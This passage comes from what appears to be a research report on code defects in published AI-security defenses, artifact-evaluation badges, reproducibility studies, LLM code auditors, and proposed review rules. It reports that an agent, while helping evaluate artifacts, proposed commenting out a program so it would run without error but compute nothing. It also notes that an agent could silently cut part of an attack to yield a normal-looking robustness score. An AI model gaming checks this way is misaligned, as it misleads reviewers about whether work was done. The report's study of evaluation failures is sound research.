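| Conference | Is evaluation required? | Artifact due | Badge decision | Final paper due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security 2026, second cycle | Only for availability | 18 June | 29 July | 11 June |
| ACM CCS 2025, second cycle | No | 1 September | 29 September | After the decision |
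| NDSS 2026, fall cycle | No | 31 October | 15 December | 17 December |

Evaluation at IEEE S&P in 2026 was also optional and came after acceptance. USENIX Security is stricter about availability. According to its *Submission instructions*, the conference withdraws acceptance if a paper fails the availability check, unless the reviewers accepted the authors' reason for not sharing.

The order of the deadlines affects whether authors can correct their paper after a reviewer finds a bug in the code. At USENIX Security, the final paper is due a week before authors submit their artifact for the two higher badges. They can still fix the code, but the paper they submitted has the old numbers. CCS authors can use the committee's feedback in the final version, and NDSS authors have two days to do so.

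The 2027 rules at USENIX Security move the artifact deadline up to three days after the paper deadline, so the reviewers who decide on acceptance can look at the code. But the rules also end replication submissions, which leaves researchers one fewer place to publish the kind of study most likely to expose a bug.

Most of the image defenses that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues re-evaluated came from machine-learning conferences, which these rules don't cover. NeurIPS, for example, invited volunteers to check papers' results through a reproducibility challenge.

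Most authors who ask for a Reproduced badge get one. Committees granted 45 of 50 requests (90%) in one round listed in *Results* on secartifacts, a website that collects badge decisions from security conferences, and 26 of 30 (87%) in another round on the site. These rates are high partly because authors volunteer for the badge and can fix problems during the review.

### Running the code of 744 papers

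In a 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues tested what outsiders can do with published code, whether or not a committee has reviewed it. They covered 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. All the papers trained and evaluated a machine-learning model, but many used it for a security task such as detecting malware or guessing passwords, so the results describe machine learning in security research generally, not just defenses of models.

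The team found no code for about 60% of the papers, even after searching the web and the authors' sites. For the 298 papers with code, the team followed the instructions and spent at most one hour on setup and debugging. If a model needed training, they stopped after 10 hours. They counted a result as the same if it was within 5% of the published figure, and kept the most favourable outcome when there was more than one.

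| Outcome | Share of the 298 artifacts |
| --- | --- |
| Didn't run | 56% |
| Ran and gave the same results | 20% |
| Ran and gave different results | 4% |
| Ran, but lacked parameters, files or outputs | 18% |

(The counts for each conference put the last share nearer 22%, and they add up to slightly more than 298.)

Of the 744 papers, 59 (8%) had code that ran and gave the published result. Only 28% of the artifacts ran without any fixes. The most common obstacle was software packages that had changed or disappeared, and many repositories also lacked files or clear instructions. One repository had more than 70 files, no instructions, and a commented-out main program. The program in another printed only "DONE!", without any measurement of the performance gain claimed in the paper.

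Of the 70 artifacts whose output could be compared with the paper, 11 (16%) gave different results. This percentage doesn't measure how many artifacts had bugs. A correct program can give a different result if someone cuts its training short or divides the data differently, and 83% of the artifacts didn't include a trained model. It's also possible for a faulty program to match its paper exactly. Olszewski and colleagues say they couldn't consider whether the implementations were correct.

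### Whether the committees helped

To test whether code sharing became more common once committees began, the same study compared the yearly share of papers with code before 2020 and from 2020 on. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

This was a weak test of what committees do. Only USENIX Security had a committee during those years, so any effect was combined with data from three conferences that had none. The test also used only ten yearly figures. There are 120 ways to choose three years out of ten, so the lowest p-value it could normally produce is about 0.008. Olszewski and colleagues begin to consider a result significant only below 0.005. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

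At USENIX Security, artifacts that went through the committee were more likely to run than those that didn't, but there were too few artifacts to test the difference statistically. Submission was also voluntary, and people who expect their code to work are more likely to submit it. When Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 artifacts from the 2022 evaluation, they agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from packages that no longer installed or data that only the committee had been allowed to see.

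A later study by much of the same team, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), allows a better comparison. The team collected 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had had artifact evaluation committees since 2017, while two similar ones, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P, had none. The team found artifacts for 579 papers (29%) and could run 35% of the artifacts, again with a one-hour limit on debugging.

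The two conferences with committees, ACSAC and WiSec, had different results. At ACSAC, the share of artifacts evaluated eventually reached 90%. Of all its artifacts, 40% ran, and those the committee had evaluated were significantly more likely to run. WiSec's artifacts did about as well as those from conferences without a committee. A committee alone therefore isn't enough, and the difference at ACSAC may come partly from how many authors take part.

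Only 3.9% of the 2,009 papers had an artifact that reproduced their results to within 10%. Most of the others had no artifact, so the low figure doesn't mean they were wrong. Many of the others that did have an artifact had released a tool without the experiments that tested it. Depending on the conference, only 26% to 48% of the artifacts were designed to reproduce results.

### What happens after the badge

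Even the highest badge doesn't guarantee that other people can run the code. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) tested 97 artifacts with that badge from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference. Some artifacts were from 2020 and the others from a recent year.

About 12% of the artifacts had disappeared or lacked key components. Of the complete ones, 27% needed resources that may be hard to obtain, and 22% didn't run within an hour. The team could reuse the remaining 43, or 44% of all the artifacts. Excluding both the missing or incomplete artifacts and those that needed scarce resources, the team could reuse 43 of roughly 62, or about 69%. These results don't show that the committees were mistaken, since the committees had the authors' help and the software still installed at the time.

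Artifacts can also contain problems that no badge covers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) ran automatic security scanners over 1,388 artifacts from papers at the four leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. The scanners raised 132,431 warnings. Rani and Rossow judged 44.8% of the findings they reviewed to be relevant to security, meaning an attacker could plausibly exploit them if someone reused the code. The most widespread warning, found in 611 artifacts, was for loading data in a way that can let a malicious file run commands.

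These flaws endanger the people who run the code but don't usually change a paper's results. They still matter for interpreting badges, because security researchers wrote these programs, and reviewers follow a checklist that wasn't meant to find security flaws.

### Which defects an evaluator can catch

The correctness checks expected of reviewers have varied. secartifacts' *Evaluator guide*, which USENIX Security reviewers used in 2023, says they needn't evaluate a paper's scientific soundness, because the program committee has already accepted the paper. But for the Reproduced badge it requires them to check that "the code actually does what the paper states it does". Similar output isn't enough, though they don't have to understand every line. ACSAC's 2026 guide also says reviewers should be confident that the artifact matches the paper overall, but its checklist for Reproduced only covers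 obtaining results that support the claims.

An evaluator can thus do two things, rerun the code and compare it with the paper. They catch different defects:

| Where the defect is | Rerunning the code | Comparing the code with the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Repeats it | Can reveal a missing or undescribed step |
| Attack | Repeats it | Reveals it only if the paper describes the attack correctly |
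| Evaluation harness | Repeats it | Can reveal it if the reviewer reads the scoring code and logs |
| Software environment | Can reveal it on a different machine | Usually misses it |

A defect in the defense is the easiest kind to find by reading the code. The second version of Sabre rounded its inputs, which the paper never mentioned, and a reviewer who read the code step by step could have noticed. The fault in the attack on the first version would have been harder to find, because the attack used BPDA, a standard technique, and a reviewer would have had to know that it should not have been used there.

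Rerunning an evaluation reveals little about whether its attack worked as intended. RepNoise's code reproduced the published figures, which is the numerical test for a Reproduced badge, even though the attack was partly training on padding. Rerunning the harness that Shaw audited would also have repeated its score. Most of the attacks never reached the agent, which the logs could have revealed but the score could not.

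Reruns are better at exposing faults in the software environment, because reviewers use their own machines or a public research platform. Olszewski and colleagues give the usual advice for making artifacts last, which is to package code in a container with the exact library versions the authors used. This prevents many failed installations, but it makes reruns less likely to expose bugs in those libraries, because the reviewer runs the same versions.

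The one-day limit causes a further problem for defenses. A smaller experiment makes most software results less precise, but it also makes a defense look better, because the attack is weaker. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy under an attack that takes five days, and provides a version with a tenth of the steps. The reviewer measures 68%. Since a weaker attack should give a higher score, the reviewer can fairly conclude that the result supports the claim. But the shorter run would give much the same impression if the full attack, correctly implemented, left only 5%.

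Committees may catch more defects than outsiders can see. Reviewers at ACSAC and USENIX Security keep their reviews and discussions confidential, and authors can fix bugs before the decision. A paper whose code was correct from the start gets the same badge as one whose authors fixed a serious error during the evaluation. Badge records therefore don't show how many code defects reviewers found.

### What the badges are good for

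The least demanding badge, which requires only that the code be publicly available, may be the most useful for checking safety claims, because outsiders need the code to confirm a defect. Qi and colleagues had the code for RepNoise and TAR. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the attack on the altered-speech detector, but it remains unconfirmed because that code was never public. A conference can prevent this by requiring a permanent public copy of the code for acceptance, even if its committee never runs it.

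Badges may also change how authors behave before anyone reviews their artifacts. USENIX Security argued in 2021 that authors sometimes overstate what their software can do, and would moderate their claims if they expected someone to check. This is plausible, and the same expectation would help authors catch bugs, since they have to reread their code to prepare it for a stranger. Neither study by Olszewski and colleagues measured this effect.

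The position paper *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* credits artifact evaluation with improving the availability and quality of artifacts, but not yet with increasing their reuse. Participation has also grown. USENIX Security's artifact evaluation committee received 40 artifacts in 2020 and 114 in 2022, when 65 earned the Reproduced badge.

### Language models as evaluators

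Reviewers spend much of their time installing software, which a language model might do instead. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. They used papers from the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues and treated that study's results as the correct answers.

The study tested models on three tasks. In the first, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the paper and the artifact's instructions and judged whether the code would run. In the second, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini tried to install and run the code in a container. The third was to detect common methodological flaws from the paper's text. The table covers the first two tasks and their combination. Its last column shows the accuracy of always answering "doesn't run".

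| Task | Papers | Runnable artifacts recognised | Accuracy | Always "doesn't run" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge from the text | 130 | 53 of 56 | 43% | 57% |
| Install and run | 311 | 23 of 82 | 66% | 74% |
| Both combined | 126 | 9 of 33 | 72% | 74% |

The combined system correctly rejected more than 85% of the artifacts that don't run, which Heye and colleagues take as evidence that it filters them out reliably. But a program that rejected everything would have caught all of them, with an overall accuracy slightly above 72%. The first row is no better evidence. The model approved 53 of the 56 papers whose code ran, but it approved 124 of all 130 papers, and three of the six it rejected did run. Heye and colleagues also write that the combined system wrongly rejected only about 7% of papers, but the rate calculated from their table is 19%.

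The agent may have done better than these figures show. Heye and colleagues count 46 artifacts as errors because the agent reported success with them although they were labelled as not running. But the label "runs" covered only code that had worked straight from the instructions, so the agent may have repaired some of these 46. They don't report how many. Both models were also small, and dated by 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

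On the third task, the system detected seven of ten common flaws, such as testing only under laboratory conditions, with an accuracy of 90% to 100%. The dataset had 30 papers, 10 of which were used to set up the method, so each remaining paper accounted for 5 percentage points of accuracy. Two flaws had too few examples to test, and on another the system did little better than chance. Of the three tasks, only this one concerns whether a study is sound, but the model is given the paper and not the code, so it can't find code defects.

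ACSAC now lets its reviewers use language models to fix setup problems and reproduce results, as long as they verify the model's output. Verification is needed because an agent can make an artifact run in a way that invalidates its results. While Heye and colleagues were developing the system for the trial, the agent proposed commenting out one artifact's entire program so that it would finish without an error, though it would have computed nothing. The team changed the agent's instructions in response. An empty program is easy to spot, but an agent could also remove only the part of an attack that crashes, and the defense's evaluation would then finish with a normal-looking robustness score.

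## What surveys of software bugs add

Audits start from suspicious papers, and badge records don't count the defects that reviewers find, so neither shows how common defects are. Software engineers have collected bugs from all kinds of machine-learning code. With a reliable number of defects per program, one could estimate how many the code for a typical defense has.

### Bugs that developers report

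In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow about three popular deep-learning libraries, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They found 149 faults in the written sources and 226 through the interviews, and sorted these 375 faults into 92 specific types in five classes.

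| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The structure of the network | Too many layers |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape or format of an array of numbers | Swapped rows and columns |
| Training | Data, loss function, settings or testing | Data not rescaled first |
| GPU usage | The use of graphics processors | Reference to the wrong device |
| API | Calls to the library | A missing call |

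Training bugs are the largest class. They include miscalculated loss functions and faulty splits between training and test data, either of which could distort a defense's score.

The most common fault in the written sources was an array of the wrong shape, which usually stops the program. Interviewees more often mentioned missing or wrong preparation of the data, which may only make the results worse. One had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and didn't understand how the program had run at all. People ask for help when a program crashes, so public bug reports probably undercount the faults that don't cause a crash, and those matter most when evaluating defenses.

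The taxonomy doesn't give a defect rate for research code. Humbatova and colleagues excluded projects with fewer than five contributors or 100 code changes, which probably rules out the repositories of many defense papers. They also left out ordinary programming errors, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point. In a random sample of 100 reports and code changes that they checked, 97 were not specific to deep learning. The harness that planted an attack only if a text field matched one of four phrases had an ordinary programming error.

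A related study by Islam and colleagues covered five libraries and drew on Stack Overflow and GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It used existing categories to sort bugs by type, cause and effect and see which were most common. It too describes how common each kind of bug is among known bugs, not how many bugs a program has.

### Faults without an error message

A silent bug changes what a program computes without stopping it. *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found* (2022) classified bugs people encountered when reusing pre-trained language models. Of these, 68.3% crashed the program and 6.4% made it run out of memory. Another 16.0% gave wrong output and 8.1% caused bad performance, so up to about a quarter may have been silent. The share seems lower in the underlying software libraries. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reviewed 1,168 reported issues and confirmed 77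 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow, about 7% of the issues.

Both figures are shares of reported bugs. Users notice crashes, but they report a wrong number only if they suspect it is wrong, so the true share of silent faults is probably higher.

Automated tests have the same difficulty. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine kinds and explains that no general test can catch them all, because the correct output depends on the function and its input. A crash is a bad sign in almost any program, but a robust accuracy of 62% may be right for one defense and badly wrong for another.

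Good figures on how long silent faults last are harder to find. The best-documented example comes from speech recognition, where popular software may have contained such faults for up to three years.

### Good scores from broken speech models

The Conformer, introduced in 2020, is a neural network for recognising and translating speech. In *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay*, Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2023) tested six widely used open-source versions of it. They varied the batch size, which is the number of recordings processed at once. This shouldn't affect the transcripts, because correct code ignores the padding added to shorter recordings. All six programs gave results that changed with the batch size.

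The team found three bugs, each of them in five of the six programs:

- Some layers that combine neighbouring values wrote non-zero numbers into the padding next to the end of a recording, and later layers read those numbers as if they were speech.
- The same thing happened in an earlier step that shortens the input to a quarter of its length.
- The code that tells the network how far apart two moments are shifted a table of numbers without allowing for padding, so values from the padding moved into the part that describes real speech.

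Papi and colleagues wrote a correct version and then put the bugs back. They also tested CTC compression, an existing technique that shortens the sequences inside the network to save time and memory. The table shows the word error rate on English speech, the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words spoken.

| Code | 1 recording at a time | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10.52 | 10.52 | 10.52 |
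| Correct, with compression | 10.64 | 10.64 | 10.64 |
| Three bugs | 11.32 | 14.25 | 54.56 |
| Three bugs, with compression | 10.39 | 10.34 | 10.81 |

An error rate of 54.56 would be easy to notice. But with batches of 1 or 10, the buggy program still beat the 15.6 and 26.61 that an older type of network had scored on the same test, so its developers would have had little reason to look for a bug. The score was also perfectly reproducible if the batch size stayed the same.

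The compression results are the most relevant to defenses. Compression slightly raises the correct program's error rate, but the increase isn't statistically significant. In the buggy program, it lowers the error rate significantly at every batch size, probably because shorter sequences need less padding. A researcher who tested compression on the buggy code would have reported an improvement in accuracy that came only from avoiding the bugs. The buggy program also has the lowest error rate in the table, 10.34.

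Translation into eight languages gave the same pattern. Compression raised the average BLEU score, which measures similarity to a human translation, by 0.29 points with the correct code and by 0.5 to 4.1 points with the buggy code.

A bug in shared code does not always cancel out when a paper compares two methods, even though both run on the same software. Compression is one example, and the attack libraries that return the last image instead of the best one could mislead in the same way. An undefended model that an attack has fooled at step 40 will usually still be fooled at step 100. With a randomised defense, success can come and go between steps, so the bug would discard more of the attack's successes. The defense would then seem to help even if it had no other effect.

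### Research code gets little testing

Papi and colleagues also read the review forms of eight conferences, journals and groups of conferences. Five forms asked for a reproducibility score and three mentioned correctness, but none explicitly asked whether the code was correct.

Few research projects seem to test their code systematically either. In *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) searched the repositories linked from accepted papers at ICML from 2014 to 2024, and at ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024. At ICML in 2024, 95% of repositories had a readme file, but only 39.2% had either of the two usual files for listing required software. At all three conferences, few repositories had a test folder, and few had a workflow that can rerun tests automatically after every change (continuous integration).

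The survey looked only at the names of files and folders, as they stood in 2025. Some projects may keep tests elsewhere, and a folder called "tests" may contain nothing that checks the attack. Wolter and Veeramacheneni also acknowledge that neural networks are hard to test, because training is expensive and the right output is often unknown. The batch-size check avoids the second problem, because two transcripts of the same recording should match even if nobody knows the right transcript.

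A tidy repository isn't strong evidence of correct results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies, spending up to 40 hours on each. They had both code and data for seven studies and reproduced six of those at least partly. Poor code documentation didn't predict failure, but seven studies are too few to settle whether it does. Their list of 20 problem types also has no entry for code that runs but computes the wrong thing, apart from two cases where an experiment's setup was missing or differed from the article.

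### What users report on GitHub

Users of research code often report problems on its GitHub page. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 such reports about reproducing results. The reports concerned 1,149 of 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2024 and at ICLR in 2026.

That is 9% of papers, but it isn't a defect rate, because some papers have no repository and many repositories have too few users for anyone to report a problem. When an agent examined three ICLR repositories with no reported problems, 14 of its 18 findings were confirmed and 3 more were real but overstated.

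Li and colleagues classed 52% to 59% of the reports at each conference as "silent wrong setup". That category is broad and includes missing model files as well as settings that contradict the paper, so not every report in it describes a silent fault. A separate category, "silent wrong number", covers code that runs to the end but gives results that disagree with the paper. It wouldn't include RepNoise's padding bug, because the faulty code produced the published numbers.

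The team then tested whether agents could find the reported problems by reading the paper and code without running anything. The best one, Codex with GPT-5.5, listed up to ten problems per paper. It identified exactly 25.4% of the reported problems in the ICLR papers, or 58.1% if naming a related problem also counts. It did worst on late crashes and silently wrong numbers, which often show up only when someone runs the program.

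The false positive rate of 3.5% measures how often the agent still reported a particular problem after the developers had fixed it, so it doesn't mean that 96.5% of the agent's findings were correct.

Reports from agents can lead to repairs if people check them first. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 36 papers. After human review, the auditors sent 20 issues to ten author teams, all of which updated or completed their code. Some of the issues concerned missing code or data rather than bugs, so ten in 36 is too high an estimate of the share of papers with bugs.

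### Comparing papers with their code

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) looked for mismatches between papers and their code. It counted only mismatches that meaningfully changed the method, such as code that applies an extra function the paper doesn't mention. It excluded plain bugs and settings that a user can change to match the paper.

Their collection has 92 confirmed mismatches from 72 real papers. The best models they tested found 46.7% of these. Models had the most trouble with steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. Sabre's undescribed rounding was this kind of mismatch. A reader can check the code for each step a paper describes, but a program also contains thousands of details that no paper needs to mention.

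The models also reported mismatches that weren't in the collection. The team checked those for 20 papers on language and vision, which raised the total to 129. In the table, false alarms lower precision and missed mismatches lower recall. The last two rows come from *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used a newer model.

| System | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, on the 129 mismatches | 88% | 51% |
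| Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 129 mismatches | 95% | 41% |
| One GPT-5.4 agent, on SciCoQA | 92% | 59% |
| Several GPT-5.4 agents, on SciCoQA | 74% | 75% |

In the last row, some agents start from the paper and others from the code. This finds more mismatches but raises more false alarms, often about trivial details. Liu and colleagues' full system, which also has the agents discuss their findings and filters out trivial ones, did better than the simpler versions.

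All these recall figures are probably too high for papers in general, because they leave out mismatches that every reader and model missed. Precision is also less certain for the last two rows, because Liu and colleagues counted real mismatches outside the collection as neither right nor wrong. Models released since then probably do better. Still, a report of no mismatches from a system like these is much weaker evidence than a confirmed mismatch, particularly as SciCoQA doesn't test for plain bugs.

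*scicode-lint* (2026) looks for bugs in scientific Python code by matching patterns of common mistakes. In 119 files from 38 papers that apply AI to other sciences, 62% of its findings were valid. Of its findings about the most serious kinds of bug, such as test data leaking into training, only 24% were valid.

Access to the code makes a large difference to automatic checks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which models read only the manuscripts. No model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors, and at most 6.1% of what any model reported was correct.

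### A rough estimate

The 129 mismatches in 20 papers average about 6.5 per paper. With SciCoQA's median codebase size of 39,272 tokens, that gives a crude estimate of one mismatch per 6,000 tokens of code. If mismatches increase in proportion to size, a defense with a codebase of 80,000 tokens would have about 13.

The figure of 6.5 is too high for papers in general, because the 20 papers were chosen for already having a known mismatch. But it is too low as a count of defects, because the models missed some mismatches and the definition leaves out plain bugs. AuditOwl found a similar median of 7 discrepancies in a random sample, although its count includes missing code.

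Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted only mismatches that users happened to report. They searched 10,636 GitHub issues from 1,890 repositories and manually confirmed 59 mismatches, or about 0.03 per repository. This differs from the previous estimate by a factor of about 200, mostly because of how thoroughly people looked for mismatches.

The number that matters for safety claims is how many papers have a defect that changes the main result. Let N be the average number of defects per repository and q the share of defects that change the result. If defects occur independently, the chance that a paper has at least one that matters is

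1 − e^(−N·q)

The table shows this chance for both values of N.

| Share of defects that change the main result (q) | N = 0.03 | N = 6.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 48% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 80% |

Even if 6.5 is right, the answer could be anywhere from under 1% to 80%. None of the surveys measures q, and q may not be stable. When Papi and colleagues put back three bugs one at a time, only one significantly worsened English speech recognition, and only with batches of 10 or more. None significantly worsened translation into German.

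One can also estimate q from the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, where code defects clearly explain two results (15%). If N is 6.5, that would put q at about 2.5%, or one defect in 40. But two cases out of thirteen are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 45%, so q could be between 0.3% and 9%.

### Why defenses may differ from other research

Bugs in ordinary classifiers usually lower accuracy, so developers catch many of them when they check disappointing results. In defense evaluations, a bug in the attack usually makes the defense look stronger, so developers have less reason to check and many of these bugs remain.

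Suppose developers fix 80% of the bugs that make their method look worse and 20% of those that make it look better. If 90 of 100 bugs make an ordinary classifier look worse, 26 bugs remain, and 8 of these (31%) make it look better. If 70 of 100 bugs make a defense look better, 62 remain, and 56 of these (90%) make it look better. The percentages are invented, but as long as developers are more likely to fix bugs that make their method look worse, defenses will keep more bugs than ordinary classifiers, and a larger share of those bugs will make the method look better.

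Some defects in the defense itself also matter more because attackers can trigger them deliberately. Suppose a bug makes a safeguard skip every reply longer than 2,000 words, and only 1% of ordinary replies are that long. In most software, such a bug would affect about 1% of uses. But an attacker who discovers it can ask for a long reply every time, so the safeguard fails on all of that attacker's harmful requests. A test on ordinary-length replies would hardly reveal the problem.

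The same incentives may lead people to find defects sooner. Researchers can publish a paper about breaking a well-known defense, while few people would look for a padding bug in somebody else's speech model. The known cases could therefore be a larger share of all defects in defense papers than in other fields, though this doesn't reduce the number of defects present when the papers appear. The effect is probably weakest for obscure defenses, which few people have a reason to attack.

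## Review rules suited to safety claims

When someone finds a defect in a published defense, usually nobody has a duty to act on it, and the person who finds it is often a volunteer. After breaking Sabre, Carlini wrote that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break defenses like it, and wondered why so few were trying. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense from one of the four leading security conferences before he did.

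Researchers get little credit for critiquing published work. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. He expected the community not to value a paper about this, so he reported it only on Twitter. They also mention a critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples that has 2% as many citations as the original. They rely on anecdotes, as they acknowledge, because few people have studied what happens to critiques.

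Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field already rewards attacks too much. Sixteen overviews of AI security and privacy cited 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. Among the cited papers from security venues, attacks outnumbered defenses by 2.1 to 1, although NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defenses. Zhang's complaint can be true even if the field gives too little credit for correcting evaluations. An attack paper in Zhang's count usually presents a new method or a new target, while a one-line correction to another team's evaluation presents neither. Carlini, for example, called his own attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting".

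Authors often cooperate, and Tramèr and colleagues got confirmation from all but one of the teams whose defenses they broke. But confirmation by e-mail doesn't change the published paper. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction. They also report that NeurIPS can't force authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance. PMLR, which publishes ICML's proceedings, requires the volume editor's permission to change a PDF, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

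ACM, which publishes the CCS proceedings, has a fuller procedure. Its *Policy on the Withdrawal, Correction, Retraction, and Removal of Works* (2018, updated in 2025) lets anyone report a problem and allows ACM to retract a paper for an honest error. But a retraction covers the whole paper, and corrections are for mistakes that don't substantively change the conclusions, so neither option fits a paper with an interesting method and a false robustness score well. The policy also didn't cover Sabre, which appeared at an IEEE conference.

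Venues have trouble agreeing on a response even when an error is easy to prove. Jessica's statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* describes a debate among computer scientists over whether to retract at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented references or let the authors correct them. Proving that a gradient is faulty takes far more work than proving that a reference doesn't exist.

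Retraction doesn't stop people from relying on a paper, either. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a sample of 120 retracted computer science papers that collected 672 citations after retraction. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes an easy partial remedy. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced that to 80%, new papers should quote 80%.

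### A place to publish refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct and whether it affects an important claim. The criticised researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would also accept critiques of papers whose results reproduce but don't support the conclusion, which is what usually happens when an attack has a bug.

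The proposal for a refutations track addresses the objection that refutations can be wrong too, citing the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which exceeded its own limit. It also addresses the worry that the track would attract nitpicking and personal feuds. It answers both with strict review and a right of reply. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track but hasn't created the refutations track.

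NeurIPS has taken a smaller step by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. The organizers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to pass review at the journal TMLR first, and the study doesn't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. It must also concern papers published since 2025, so the track excludes a new audit of, say, a 2020 defense that people still use.

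A conference on information retrieval has a rule worth copying. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* refuses submissions from researchers who repeat their own experiments.

### Why a safety claim needs more evidence

A performance claim describes an average, but a safety claim is about the worst case, because an attacker can deliberately repeat a failure that ordinary users would rarely meet. Qi and colleagues draw this distinction for open-weight models, where a developer might ask whether ordinary users will remove a safeguard by accident or whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. Results for the first question provide little evidence about the second.

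Other people also act on these claims. Qi and colleagues point out that policymakers have begun to consider durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open models. A developer who releases weights because of a false robustness score can't take them back, whereas a company misled by a false accuracy score can switch to another model. Most defects in attack code make the defense look better, so the errors that go uncaught mostly overstate its robustness.

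Zhang sees the higher standard as part of the problem. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, while a defense is expected to hold for many models, datasets and attackers. Much of this burden comes from how authors phrase their claims. Qi and colleagues compare safeguards with household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to buyers even though nobody expects the safe to withstand explosives.

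### Seven rules

The following rules are inferences from the documented failures. No conference appears to use them as a set, and nobody has measured how well they would work.

1. **Freeze the code at submission.** Authors deposit the code that produced the paper's numbers on the day they submit, and log every later change in public, with the main result before and after. Bug fixes remain welcome. If a change adds a component that the paper doesn't describe, as happened repeatedly with Sabre, reviewers treat the result as a new defense. NeurIPS already recommends the Software Heritage archive for its reproducibility papers, and the archive gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

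2. **Require controls with known answers.** The same attack and harness must succeed on the undefended model and on a planted case. Authors also report robust accuracy at a limit no defense can survive, and run a script that confirms every attacked input stayed within the stated limit. They should report results for each attack separately. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, every defense tested against single-turn attacks made some attack more successful, which an average could hide.

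3. **Repeat the attack and report the worst result.** If an attack succeeds in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 20%, five runs reveal the weakness 67% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to reach 95%. Authors have to state n, because the worst of 14 runs will tend to look worse than the worst of five. For language models, a person should check the responses in the worst run, since a judge's false alarms can produce an extreme score too.

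4. **Get a second implementation of the main attack from someone else.** The second version counts only if it also works on the undefended model, and the paper reports whichever version does more damage. This rule answers cases like RepNoise, which looked much weaker under a standard trainer. Agents make it affordable. Fang and colleagues report that 82% of their agents' runs finished within an hour.

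5. **Review the lines that compute gradients and scores.** Authors list the files and line numbers where the program calculates the loss, limits the attacker's changes, picks the final input, and decides whether the attack succeeded. For many projects that is probably a few hundred lines, which someone who knows the field can read in an afternoon.

6. **Limit the wording to the attacks tested.** "Robust to fine-tuning" would become, for example, "accuracy stayed below 30% in all 14 runs of each of three fine-tuning attacks, up to 500 steps". This applies to the title and abstract too, because many readers see nothing else.

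7. **Create a badge for independent attack.** Unlike the Reproduced badge, it would mean that people with no stake in the defense tried to break it, and it would state how long they spent, what access they had and what they achieved. A defense that lost half its claimed robustness could still carry the badge with the lower number.

Language-model judges need extra checks under the fifth rule. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, and JADES matched the human labels most closely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends recording the judge's version and prompt, and checking that its verdicts stay the same after harmless changes such as different formatting. It also warns against using one model both to guide the attack and to score the final result, though its own experiments did this for two attacks.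 If researchers replace the model inside a judge, they have to validate the judge again.

### The known cases against the rules

In the table, "shown" means that someone ran this kind of check on the case and it exposed the fault or the false score. "Inferred" means that the check should have worked, but nobody has tried it on that case. The resource requirements are rough estimates, except for the eight days, the five runs and the number of participants.

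| Case | Fault | Check | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabre, first version | Attack used a crude gradient where a good one existed | Control at an impossible limit, then line review | Minutes, then hours | Shown |
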